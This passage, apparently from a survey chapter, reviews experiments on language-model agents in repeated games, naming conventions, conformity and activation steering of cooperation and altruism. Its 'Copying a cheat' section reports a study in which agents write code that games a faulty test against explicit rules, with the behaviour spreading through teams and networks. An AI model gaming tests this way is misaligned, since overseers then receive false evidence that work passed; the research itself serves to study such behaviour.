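In repeated games, a model can fail to be selfish as well as fair. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two older GPT models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in games that the models knew would last ten rounds. The main prompt listed the points a player could win but didn't tell the models to win as many as they could. Adding an explicit goal didn't change the main result in the prisoner's dilemma.

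Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a ten-round game with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 against a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times, earning 90 points and leaving its partner with 10. If it had forgiven the partner straight away and cooperated throughout, it would have earned 72. Continuing to defect earned more because this partner never retaliated. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the partner would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the best possible reply and earns 95.

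GPT-4 did much worse in a version of the honeymoon couple's problem. Each player got 10 points if they met at its favourite event, 7 if they met at the other's and nothing if they missed each other. The partner alternated between the two events, as people often do in this game, but GPT-4 went to its favourite every time. They met in only half the rounds, so GPT-4 earned 50 points when it could have earned 85 by following the same pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-4 could predict the partner's pattern when asked but didn't act on its prediction.

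So GPT-4 failed here by every standard, including self-interest. Its unforgiving play may not be typical of early models. Tewolde and colleagues cite work by Fontana and others that found some early models more forgiving than people.

### Asking for a whole strategy

A record of moves shows only how a model played against the partners it met. To tell whether its strategy is an equilibrium, we also need to know how it would play against others. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 what they would do in the first round and after each of the four possible results of a round. They asked each model each of these five questions 50 times, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and calling the two actions L and R. How often a model chose each action in the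 five cases gives its strategy, if we assume that its choice depends only on the previous round.

The prompt defined the final reward as the total number of points but didn't include an instruction to maximise it. All five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and all but Gemini always cooperated in the first round. They differed mainly in how they responded to defection. GPT-4o retaliated permanently, while Claude defected once after a partner exploited it and then went back to cooperating.

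Pal and colleagues count a strategy as a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against itself. All five strategies meet this test if the game never ends, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's do if the game has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each round.

Claude's strategy only narrowly fails to be an equilibrium. An opponent that always defects alternates between 5 points when Claude cooperates and 1 when Claude retaliates. That averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation, but the defector has a slight advantage because the 5 comes first and the game may end before the 1. With a 1 per cent chance of the game ending after each round, the defector expects about 301 points and a cooperator 300. A strategy can therefore fail to be an equilibrium even when a selfish opponent has little reason to exploit it.

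The models were also inconsistent when Pal and colleagues told them how likely the game was to continue. Gemini and GPT-5 cooperated less as the continuation probability fell, as a selfish player should, but none of their strategies was an equilibrium. Llama always used permanent retaliation, which was an equilibrium every time, even at a continuation probability of 0.5, where it is only just stable. Llama thus met the standard although it did not respond to the incentives; in the terms used for the three drivers, it conformed without tracking anything.

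A selfish player who knows which round is last should defect in it. When the models played exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 did so, after cooperating in the first nine. The other four cooperated to the end, although defecting in the last round would have earned them 2 more points against a cooperative partner. Two models that cooperated in every round earned 30 points each, whereas players who reasoned back from the last round would have defected in every round and earned 10 each.

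We can't tell from this whether the four models were being fair or just hadn't noticed that the last round was different. Adding an instruction to maximise their own points made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost constantly. CoopEval's newer models were given a similar instruction and still cooperated in much of their repeated play.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2) responded more strongly to their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. They still played the last round differently from one another. All three cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperating is always in a player's own interest, so they don't simply tend to defect regardless of the payoffs. The non-reasoning models did not always cooperate in that game.

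### Generations of agents

People often help strangers they will never meet again, partly because others will hear about it. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether language models could develop this kind of cooperation. Twelve agents, all running the same model, started with 10 units each. They met in pairs for 12 rounds, never with the same partner twice. In each pair, one agent chose how much to give, and the other received double that amount. The giver could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and what the recipient's partner in that round had given before that.

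Each agent wrote itself a one-sentence strategy. After the game, the richer half survived and passed on their strategies as advice to six new agents, which then wrote their own. This went on for ten generations. The agents were instructed to maximise their final number of units and told that the best-performing half would survive.

Cooperation rose on average among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, rose only weakly among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents and fell among GPT-4o agents. But it failed to develop in two of the five Claude populations. The first generation in those two gave an average of 44 and 47 per cent of its units, compared with 50 to 54 per cent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation develops only if initial giving is above a threshold, similar to those that determine whether fair division takes over in the cake game, though five runs are too few to show it.

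Selection may not be the main cause of these changes. In the best Claude run, new agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's new agents wrote less generous ones. If this happens regularly, giving could rise among Claude agents even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) makes the same point, and its experiment includes populations without selection for comparison. There is some evidence that selection helped. The survivors were increasingly generous in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two for GPT-4o.

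In another version, the agents could also pay to punish each other. Claude agents did so in 0.06 per cent of meetings and ended up somewhat richer than without the option. Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of meetings and became much poorer, so an agent can evidently learn to punish without learning when punishment is worthwhile.

### Agreeing on a name

In the naming game, nobody has to give anything up to cooperate. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They told the agents to maximise their own points given what the other player did, but didn't tell them that they belonged to a population. Once everyone uses the same name, an agent that tries another gets −50 points instead of 100, so any name can be an equilibrium. With these payoffs we should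 expect the agents to agree on a name, so the interesting question is which one they choose.

Some populations favoured particular names even though their members started with no preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how Llama 3.1 reacted to its first few meetings in a version with two names, Q and M. After a success it nearly always kept the name, and after a failure it nearly always switched. But after failing with M and then with Q, it went back to M 85 per cent of the time, whereas after failing with Q and then with M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time, so agents drifted towards M.

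In a small population, a few lucky early matches can still lead the agents to settle on Q. Luck averages out in a large one, which is why *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that large populations of the same model always settled on the same word, if they agreed at all. The word varied between models. Given a choice between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agreed on "her", and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences, so testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this difference.

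Both words had the same payoffs, so neither self-interest nor efficiency could explain which one a population settled on. Binmore thinks people use fairness to choose among equilibria, but these populations settled on a word because of a quirk of the model that no agent needed to know about. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, found that populations of three open models always reached agreement, but in quite different ways: one model was permissive about accepting words, another was conservative and the third was almost mechanical.

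A convention that its users keep only because it usually works can be very easy to overturn. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival to an established name, to see how many it would take to convert the rest. These agents had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the name. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker name even without them.

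### Games without a payoff table

All these experiments gave the models the payoffs, but real tasks rarely specify them. In an example from Anagnou and Salge, a firm tells its purchasing agent to "get a good deal", while the agent also tries to be helpful to the supplier's agent. Neither aim has a score, so we can't use payoffs to predict what two such agents will come to expect of each other.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) worry that language models given explicit payoffs may just repeat strategies they remember from training. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, their agents share a renewable resource, such as a fishery, without being told how their effort affects their earnings. The agents have to infer this from their own results and those of a few others. They can punish one another at a cost to themselves, and each round they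 propose rules in their own words and vote on which to adopt. Models differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation. But the experimenters still supplied part of the agents' motive by starting some populations off as altruistic and others as selfish, and by removing any agent whose savings fell below zero.

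## What makes language models change their play

Whoever writes a prompt for a game chooses its wording, layout and units of payment as well as the agent's goal. An agent that understands reciprocity should ignore the wording, layout and units, and consider whether it will meet its partner again and how that partner has behaved. Experimenters can test this by changing one thing at a time. An agent that cooperates less with a stream of strangers than with a regular partner may understand reciprocity, although a selfish agent would do the same. But if turning a paragraph into a bullet list makes the agent cooperate less, something other than reciprocity is affecting its choice.

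### Partners who come and go

In a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Those who kept the same partner cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 28.5 per cent for those whose partners kept changing. A stranger can't repay you later for cooperating now, so both selfish and fair-minded players have reason to cooperate less.

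In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) gave this game to five small open models, and most of them didn't react this way. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round whoever its partner was. Falcon's cooperation rate stayed above 87 per cent in both conditions, and Gemma's fell only from 93 to 88 per cent. Llama 3.1 cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one, and Phi's cooperation rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

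This is weak evidence. The models are small and fairly old, and each model played each condition only once. Unlike the fixed partner, the changing partners had no memory, so Phi may have been reacting to how those partners played.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a much larger human experiment, in which each player chose one action per round for all of their neighbours. One version placed 625 players on a grid with four neighbours each. Another placed 604 on an uneven network, where players had between two and sixteen neighbours. In a control condition, the neighbours changed every round. Nine open models cooperated at very different rates, and the researchers chose Llama 4 for the full comparison because its average was closest to people's. The table shows average cooperation, with the standard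 deviation between players in brackets.

| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

As a group, the Llama 4 agents behaved much like people, with cooperation falling in the early rounds and then levelling off. But when neighbours kept changing, people cooperated less on both networks, while the Llama 4 agents cooperated less on the grid and more on the uneven network.

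The individual agents were less like people because they were too similar to one another, especially on the grid. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, simulated players who each tossed the same biased coin matched the spread of human behaviour better than Llama 4 did.

The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. A person's chance of cooperating changes roughly in a straight line with the share of neighbours who have just cooperated, and the line depends on whether that person has just cooperated or defected. Llama 4's responses were often steeper, and on the grid they sloped in the opposite direction after an agent had defected. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the group's fluctuations more lifelike on fixed networks, but didn't correct these responses. A population of agents can therefore cooperate about as often as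 people do even when its members respond to each other differently.

### The same game in other units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number, like switching from pounds to pence, leaves each player's best responses and the game's equilibria unchanged. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models would play the same way after such a change. In each game, two copies of a model played ten rounds as suspects under interrogation, with instructions to minimise their own penalties. The basic penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran 10,000 games in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each agent's prompt also included a one-line persona, "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

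The table shows each model's lowest and highest average cooperation across the ten scales, and how many percentage points more it cooperated with the cooperative persona than with the selfish one.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Persona effect, factors up to 0.1 | Persona effect, larger factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
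| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Every model's cooperation changed with the units of the penalties, and Grok's varied by 64 points. Large real stakes can make fair-minded players stop cooperating, as they do in Rabin's model. But these penalties had no value outside the game at any scale, and Grok and GPT showed the opposite pattern, cooperating least when the numbers were small.

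Strangely, when the penalties were smallest, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. Qwen and Grok did so at larger scales too. The models may sometimes have mistaken penalties for points. To a player who makes this mistake, cooperating always seems to earn more points, so a selfish player would cooperate. A cooperative player making the same mistake would choose the other option, which seems to give both players 6 points instead of 2. This guess doesn't explain why the mistake would depend on the units. Han and colleagues suggest other causes, such as fractional payoffs being rare in training data, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

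Within each model, the effect of the units also varied about twofold between languages. Some of this variation may come from the prompts, because the Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but asked the agents to maximise a reward.

Han and colleagues also measured how an agent's next move depended on the previous round. Tit-for-tat depends only on the partner's last move, but in all five models the agent's own last move mattered more than its partner's. Qwen was less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. The personas may account for some of the influence of the agent's own last move, because an agent whose persona makes it cooperate throughout will seem to be following its own last move.

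### A paragraph or a list

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only the layout of an instruction. Their agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and each agent's persona described it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

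Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when given the paragraph and 23.0 per cent when given the bullet list. They earned about 1.5 points less per round with the bullet list. The largest gap in cooperation between any two layouts was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek V3.2.

Other changes mattered less. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points and the other models' by less than 10. In an earlier audit by the same team, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the moral wording tended to raise cooperation. Changing how the history of play was presented had a clear effect only on GPT-5.2, a small one of 6.2 points. The two audits use the same game and mostly the same models, so they aren't independent evidence.

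The large effect on GPT-5.2 came partly from how its agents reacted to each other. When GPT-5.2 played against four fixed strategies, switching from the paragraph to the list changed its cooperation by only 27.1 points on average. If the list makes an agent slightly more likely to defect, a partner that retaliates can turn one defection into many, but a strategy such as *cooperate* won't. The layout also affected Claude and Gemini more when they played against copies of themselves, but it affected DeepSeek less. Since reciprocity can magnify the effect of layout, a large effect doesn't show that the agents ignored each other.

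### A partner who resembles you

Telling an agent how similar its partner is seems more relevant than changing a layout. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, nine models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which nearly all of them normally defect. The prompt included a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent. Six models always defected at 0 per cent, switched fully to cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80, and always cooperated at 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80, its highest rate, but never at 100. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

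There is a serious argument for cooperating with someone who thinks as you do, which Douglas Hofstadter called *superrationality*. Suppose both traders in the swap intend to send their books, and that if Row changes its mind, there is a chance *b* that Column does too. By keeping its book, Row then expects

*b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 5 = 5 − 4*b*

points. It gets 3 by sending, so sending is at least as good if *b* is 1/2 or more. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. *Evidential decision theory* tells Row to treat its own choice as evidence of what Column will do. *Causal decision theory* objects that Row's choice has no effect on Column's, so Row still gains 2 points by keeping the book if Column sends. GPT tended to reason in the causal way, which would explain why it always defected.

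Several results suggest that the other models were reasoning about the score. They used superrational arguments more often in their written reasoning as the score rose, in up to 96 per cent of answers, and mostly did not mention concern for joint welfare. Their choices also changed fairly predictably when the experimenters altered the payoffs, especially when the models reasoned for longer.

But the source of the score made little difference to how the models played. The experimenters told them that the score was based on one of ten sources, including answers to moral dilemmas, a personality test and random coin tosses. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores even when these came from coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random score reached 100 per cent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when the prompt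 listed the score as unavailable.

The models also rated their own similarity generously. A formula that compared their answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult expert questions, gave low similarity scores, and the models then defected almost every time and earned an average of 1.02 points. When they instead read each other's answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores and earned an average of 1.62 points. In this game, each player gets 1 point if both defect and 2 if both cooperate.

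So the models seem to recognise when a known argument applies and follow it competently, but they often don't check its main premise, that the score is evidence of what the partner will do. Even when they do check it, the argument is based on self-interest and doesn't require any idea that partners owe each other cooperation.

### Going along with the group

In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, language models changed correct answers to match those of a unanimous group. According to Anagnou and Salge, the models conformed more when the majority was larger or when the models were less certain of the answer.

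People conform for at least two reasons: they may think the others know better, or they may want the others to accept them. Zhu's design can't separate these. Bito and colleagues tried to in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026). In a simulated meeting, each of six models heard colleagues argue for one side of a question with no correct answer, then voted. Five conformed more if the prompt said that the colleagues had extra information. Four conformed more if the ballot was named instead of secret, and five if the vote would count in a performance review. Llama 3.1 8B didn't react to any of these changes.

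A named ballot gives no evidence about which side is right, so the models that reacted to it behaved as if the others' opinion of them mattered, even though no colleague existed and no review would take place. Anagnou and Salge call this an *emulated stake*. The model acts as though acceptance matters because it learned from text written by people who cared about being accepted.

There is some evidence that the tendency to conform comes from human text rather than later training. In Zhu's experiment, training the models to follow instructions made them conform less. The drop was large for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but slight for Mistral and Qwen2, which hadn't conformed much to begin with.

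Another example is harder to interpret. Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between human-written and machine-written product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries. The models chose the machine-written text more often than human raters did. Anagnou and Salge read this as an inherited preference for one's own group, but the models may instead have preferred a familiar style.

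An inherited tendency can also be wrong for the model's situation. Someone who goes along with colleagues may be protecting a working relationship, but a model may conform when it has nothing to gain. It may also fail to react when another agent can help or harm it.

### Copying a cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when following the group means breaking an explicit rule. Across 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents had to solve programming problems. One test in each problem was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, or they could cheat by writing code that returned whatever answer the faulty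 test expected.

In most of the experiments, agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code, often with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most, cheated in different experiments.

| What the agent saw | Cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, in the first round | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
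| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

Most of the first-round cheating in teams came from one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone and saw this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see it. The rate of cheating with no accepted cheat in view varied between experiments. In one it was 44 per cent, but a single accepted cheat still raised it to 96 per cent.

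Rejecting cheats did little to stop other agents from cheating. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. When the record itself labelled a cheat as rejected, most agents copied it.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

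The habit of cheating lasted only under some conditions. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

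### What others do and what they approve

A teammate's cheat affects what an agent expects others to do, which Bicchieri calls its empirical expectations. A label or warning can affect its normative expectations, which are about what others think it should do. When the record shows that a teammate's cheat was rejected, the two conflict. Most of Vaid's agents then followed what the teammate had done, much as players in Bicchieri and Xiao's dictator games followed what others did.

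An agent's odds of copying a cheat were about 22 times higher when the record labelled it accepted than when it was rejected, unlabelled, or accepted and later reversed. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating even when no teammate had cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the label as permission, and the agents often cited it in their written reasoning to explain why they copied.

The audit experiment counts against the idea that selfish agents may simply have learned from the label that cheating gets code accepted. The record in that experiment showed that the acceptance had been reversed and the teammate penalised, yet 68 per cent of agents copied the cheat. An agent that tracked its incentives would presumably have avoided the penalty.

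Vaid's other explanation is that a teammate's cheat showed the agent how to pass the faulty test. Honest code always failed that test, so the cheat may have been the only working solution the agent had seen. In one experiment, showing agents a working cheat without saying who wrote it raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing it to a teammate whose code had been accepted made no further difference. Agents may therefore sometimes copy a cheat without having any view about the group.

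How much agents responded to another agent's objection depended on when it came. In a team chat, an honest agent's warning about the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18, while a message from the cheater endorsing the cheat had no effect. Once the record automatically labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. The rule was always in every agent's instructions, so most of these agents gave more weight to the label than to both the rule and a teammate's reminder of it.

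Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently from the other models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An agent guided by norms would do this, but so could a model trained against this particular kind of cheating. Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. About four fifths of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so most of the detailed results come from one model doing one kind of task.

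Agents can do well by following what their group approves of, if the group has stated it clearly. Gupta and colleagues removed parts of their shared-resource game to see which ones sustained cooperation. Populations that could neither imitate successful neighbours nor vote on a shared rule lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Allowing only imitation raised this to just 17.6 rounds, while allowing only voting raised it to about 27. Imitation can spread overfishing, because an agent that overfishes does well until the fish run out.

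### People are swayed too

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard that people fail. People can reverse a choice when someone describes the same problem differently, and they break rules more often after seeing signs that others have broken them. They are also more helpful to strangers who share their birthday, though a shared birthday is about as irrelevant as a similarity score based on coin tosses. Reacting to such cues therefore can't prove that an agent has no idea of reciprocity.

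The effects seem to differ in size and direction between people and models. Han and colleagues note that changing the stakes usually has modest effects on people, mostly in the same direction within a given game, and that these effects are clearest when the stakes are large relative to income. A mere change of units sometimes had huge effects on the models, and the direction differed from one model to another. People also cut their cooperation by half when their partners kept changing, so they responded to the feature of the game that mattered most, whatever else influenced them. Most of Gao and Raffo's models did not respond to it, though better models might.

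But neither Han's team nor Ye's gave people the same variations. A persona is also an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions. If a bullet list makes "maximise your payoff" read more like an order, the model may be following its user's instructions more strictly, which is weak evidence of how it regards its partner. A fairer test would give people and current models the same instructions with and without bullet points, then change their partners, and compare which change affects each group more.

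## What has been found inside the models

If turning a paragraph into a bullet list changes how often a model cooperates, something inside the model must respond to the list. Researchers can look for it directly in open models, which they can download. They can record a model's internal activity while it plays and change that activity to see what happens.

### Reading and steering a model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes long lists of numbers through a series of layers, each of which adds to them. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the answer forms gradually across the layers, so researchers can take the list at an earlier layer and convert it as if it were the final one, a method called the *logit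 lens*. Suppose that after layer 10 this gives "Cooperate" a probability of 0.03 and "Defect" 0.01, with the rest going to other words. Counting only the two actions, the probability is 0.75 for cooperation and 0.25 for defection. The reading is rougher at early layers, which may not store information in the form that the last layer uses.

To change a model's choices, researchers first look for a *direction*. They run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as generous and selfish ones, average the lists of numbers that describe its activity for each set, and subtract one average from the other. With lists of only two numbers, if the averages were (4, 1) for generous prompts and (2, 2) for selfish ones, the direction would be (2, −1). *Steering* means adding some multiple of the direction to the model's activity while it works on a new prompt. If this changes the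 model's choices, activity along that direction can affect them, which researchers can't establish by only reading the activity.

### Cooperation that depends on two words

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) applied both methods to the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of a model played 50 rounds with the usual payoffs, each told to maximise its own total. The prompt named the game and mentioned that mutual defection was the Nash equilibrium. When the models had to answer with a single word, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B cooperated in every round. The much smaller Llama 3 8B cooperated in about 2 per cent of rounds.

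The threat of retaliation can make cooperation stable in a game with no known end. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat constant cooperation as a failure to play the equilibrium, which would be right for a single round, but the prompt mentioned only "many rounds". The larger models did in effect retaliate, since they almost always defected when Llama 3 8B was their partner.

In Llama 3 8B, the logit lens showed defection as the more likely choice through the first 24 of the 32 layers. The probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 at layer 30, the second-to-last, before the final layer cut it to 0.39. In the other two models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined, the probability also peaked late, at 0.97, but ended higher, at 0.82 for Llama 3 70B and 0.59 for Qwen2.5 72B. In the version of Llama 3 8B not yet trained to follow instructions, it reached about 0.99 and never fell. The tendency to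 cooperate therefore came from the original training on text, and later training weakened it.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that the size of the final drop explains how the models play when they reason step by step, but their own results don't fit this. Llama 3 70B had the smallest drop of the three models, yet it defected almost every time when it reasoned first.

Researchers could control whether Llama 3 8B cooperated by fixing its activity along a single direction, at one layer and only at the last position of the prompt. As they raised the activity's value along this direction from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperation rose at every step, from 0 to about 0.93, and the model's text stayed fluent. But when they repeated the search for a direction on new prompts, they found a nearly unrelated one, and fixing the activity along it had little effect. They tested only Llama 3 8B, which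 normally defects, so we don't know whether a similar direction produces the larger models' cooperation.

The direction doesn't seem to represent cooperation in general either. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 4 points each if both go after the stag, a lone stag hunter gets nothing, and anyone who hunts a hare gets 3. Hunting the stag is the cooperative choice, but the steering that made the model cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma pushed it towards hunting the hare.

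Lekeas and Stamatopoulos changed the prompt in steps to find out what the cooperation depended on. They first removed the game's name. Then they doubled each payoff and added 1, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Finally, they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square". The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
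|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Name removed | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The larger models kept cooperating reliably under every change except the new labels. The late rise inside Llama 3 8B also disappeared with the new labels. This model's defection depended on the presentation too, since it began to cooperate once the prompt no longer named the game.

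Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then generated 48 games with random payoffs and the same neutral labels. Six were social dilemmas like the prisoner's dilemma, and in these the three larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time. But even without the words, the models were not skilled selfish players. Across all 48 games, average play was close to an equilibrium in 42 per cent of games for Qwen2.5 72B, 17 per cent for Qwen2.5 32B, 8 per cent for Llama 3 8B and none for Llama 3 70B. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the models fail to play equilibria because a word-triggered circuit suppresses such play, not because they lack competence. The random games suggest that they lack competence as well.

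The results do support the narrower claim that the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" trigger these models' steady cooperation. That counts against the idea that a norm guides the models, because choosing Square hurts the partner just as much as choosing Defect. It isn't conclusive, since a player can also use a label to recognize which norm applies. A person who would never "defect" on a partner might choose Square without noticing that it has the same effect.

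We also can't infer much about current frontier systems from four fairly small 2024 models. Some later open models behave similarly. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B almost always cooperated when they answered without reasoning, but GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell to about 25 per cent when it could see a long history of play. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates also changed unpredictably between versions, so a mechanism that explains one model's cooperation may be absent from its successor.

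### Steering generosity

A direction that works in several games would be better evidence of a general disposition than one tied to two words. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, looked for an altruism direction in Qwen 2.5 7B. They derived it from the model's answers to moral dilemmas on topics such as charity and helping coworkers, then used it to steer the model in six games. In the dictator game, the model normally gave away $15 of its $100, but with steering it gave up to $55. Steering in the opposite direction had weaker effects, and at high strengths it sometimes made the model give more, so altruism and selfishness may not be two ends of one scale inside the model.

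The steered model's writing didn't always match its actions. In a game where the model could compensate a player it had harmed, strong steering tripled the altruism rating of its answers, as judged by another language model, but raised its payments by only 50%. The gap was larger when Sun and Zhang steered towards forgiveness. In a trust game with a partner who had previously returned nothing, the steered model sounded more forgiving but sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence with small sums of around $30, while the unsteered model was more willing to take a risk.

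Sun and Zhang also found a partly separate direction for how altruistic the model expects other players to be. This is closest to what Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, and they did not look for a normative one.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B play the dictator game. The model gave away 49 per cent of its money when told it was a "generous" decision maker and 22 per cent when told it was a "selfish" one. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many features that are easier to interpret, and picked out the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the two prompts. Among these, the features that were also more active on tasks needing several steps of reasoning had the largest effect on giving. Setting them to their values under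 the selfish prompt lowered giving under the generous prompt by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to features associated with quick judgments lowered it by only 1.0 point.

Zhang and colleagues combined the features into one direction and tested it unchanged in other games. As the investor in a trust game, the model normally sent 16.4 per cent of its money. Steering one way raised this to 43.2 per cent, and steering the other way cut it to 2.8 per cent. Contributions to a shared pot changed in the same way, so the direction clearly isn't specific to one game. Steering hardly affected answers to three arithmetic puzzles.

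It is less clear that the direction represents altruism. Steering towards generosity also made responders in the ultimatum game demand larger offers, whereas an altruist who wanted the proposer to do well would accept smaller ones. The direction may represent a preference for equal splits, which would be closer to fairness, or it may just push answers towards half of whatever is available. The arithmetic puzzles don't rule out the second explanation, because each has one correct answer, which isn't a share of anything.

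### What would count as norm-guidance?

Even a clear altruism direction wouldn't show that a model treats any rule as binding. One candidate for better evidence is a single representation of obligation that is active across differently worded games, and in judgments of others as well as in the model's own choices. For promises, we could look for it with four tests:

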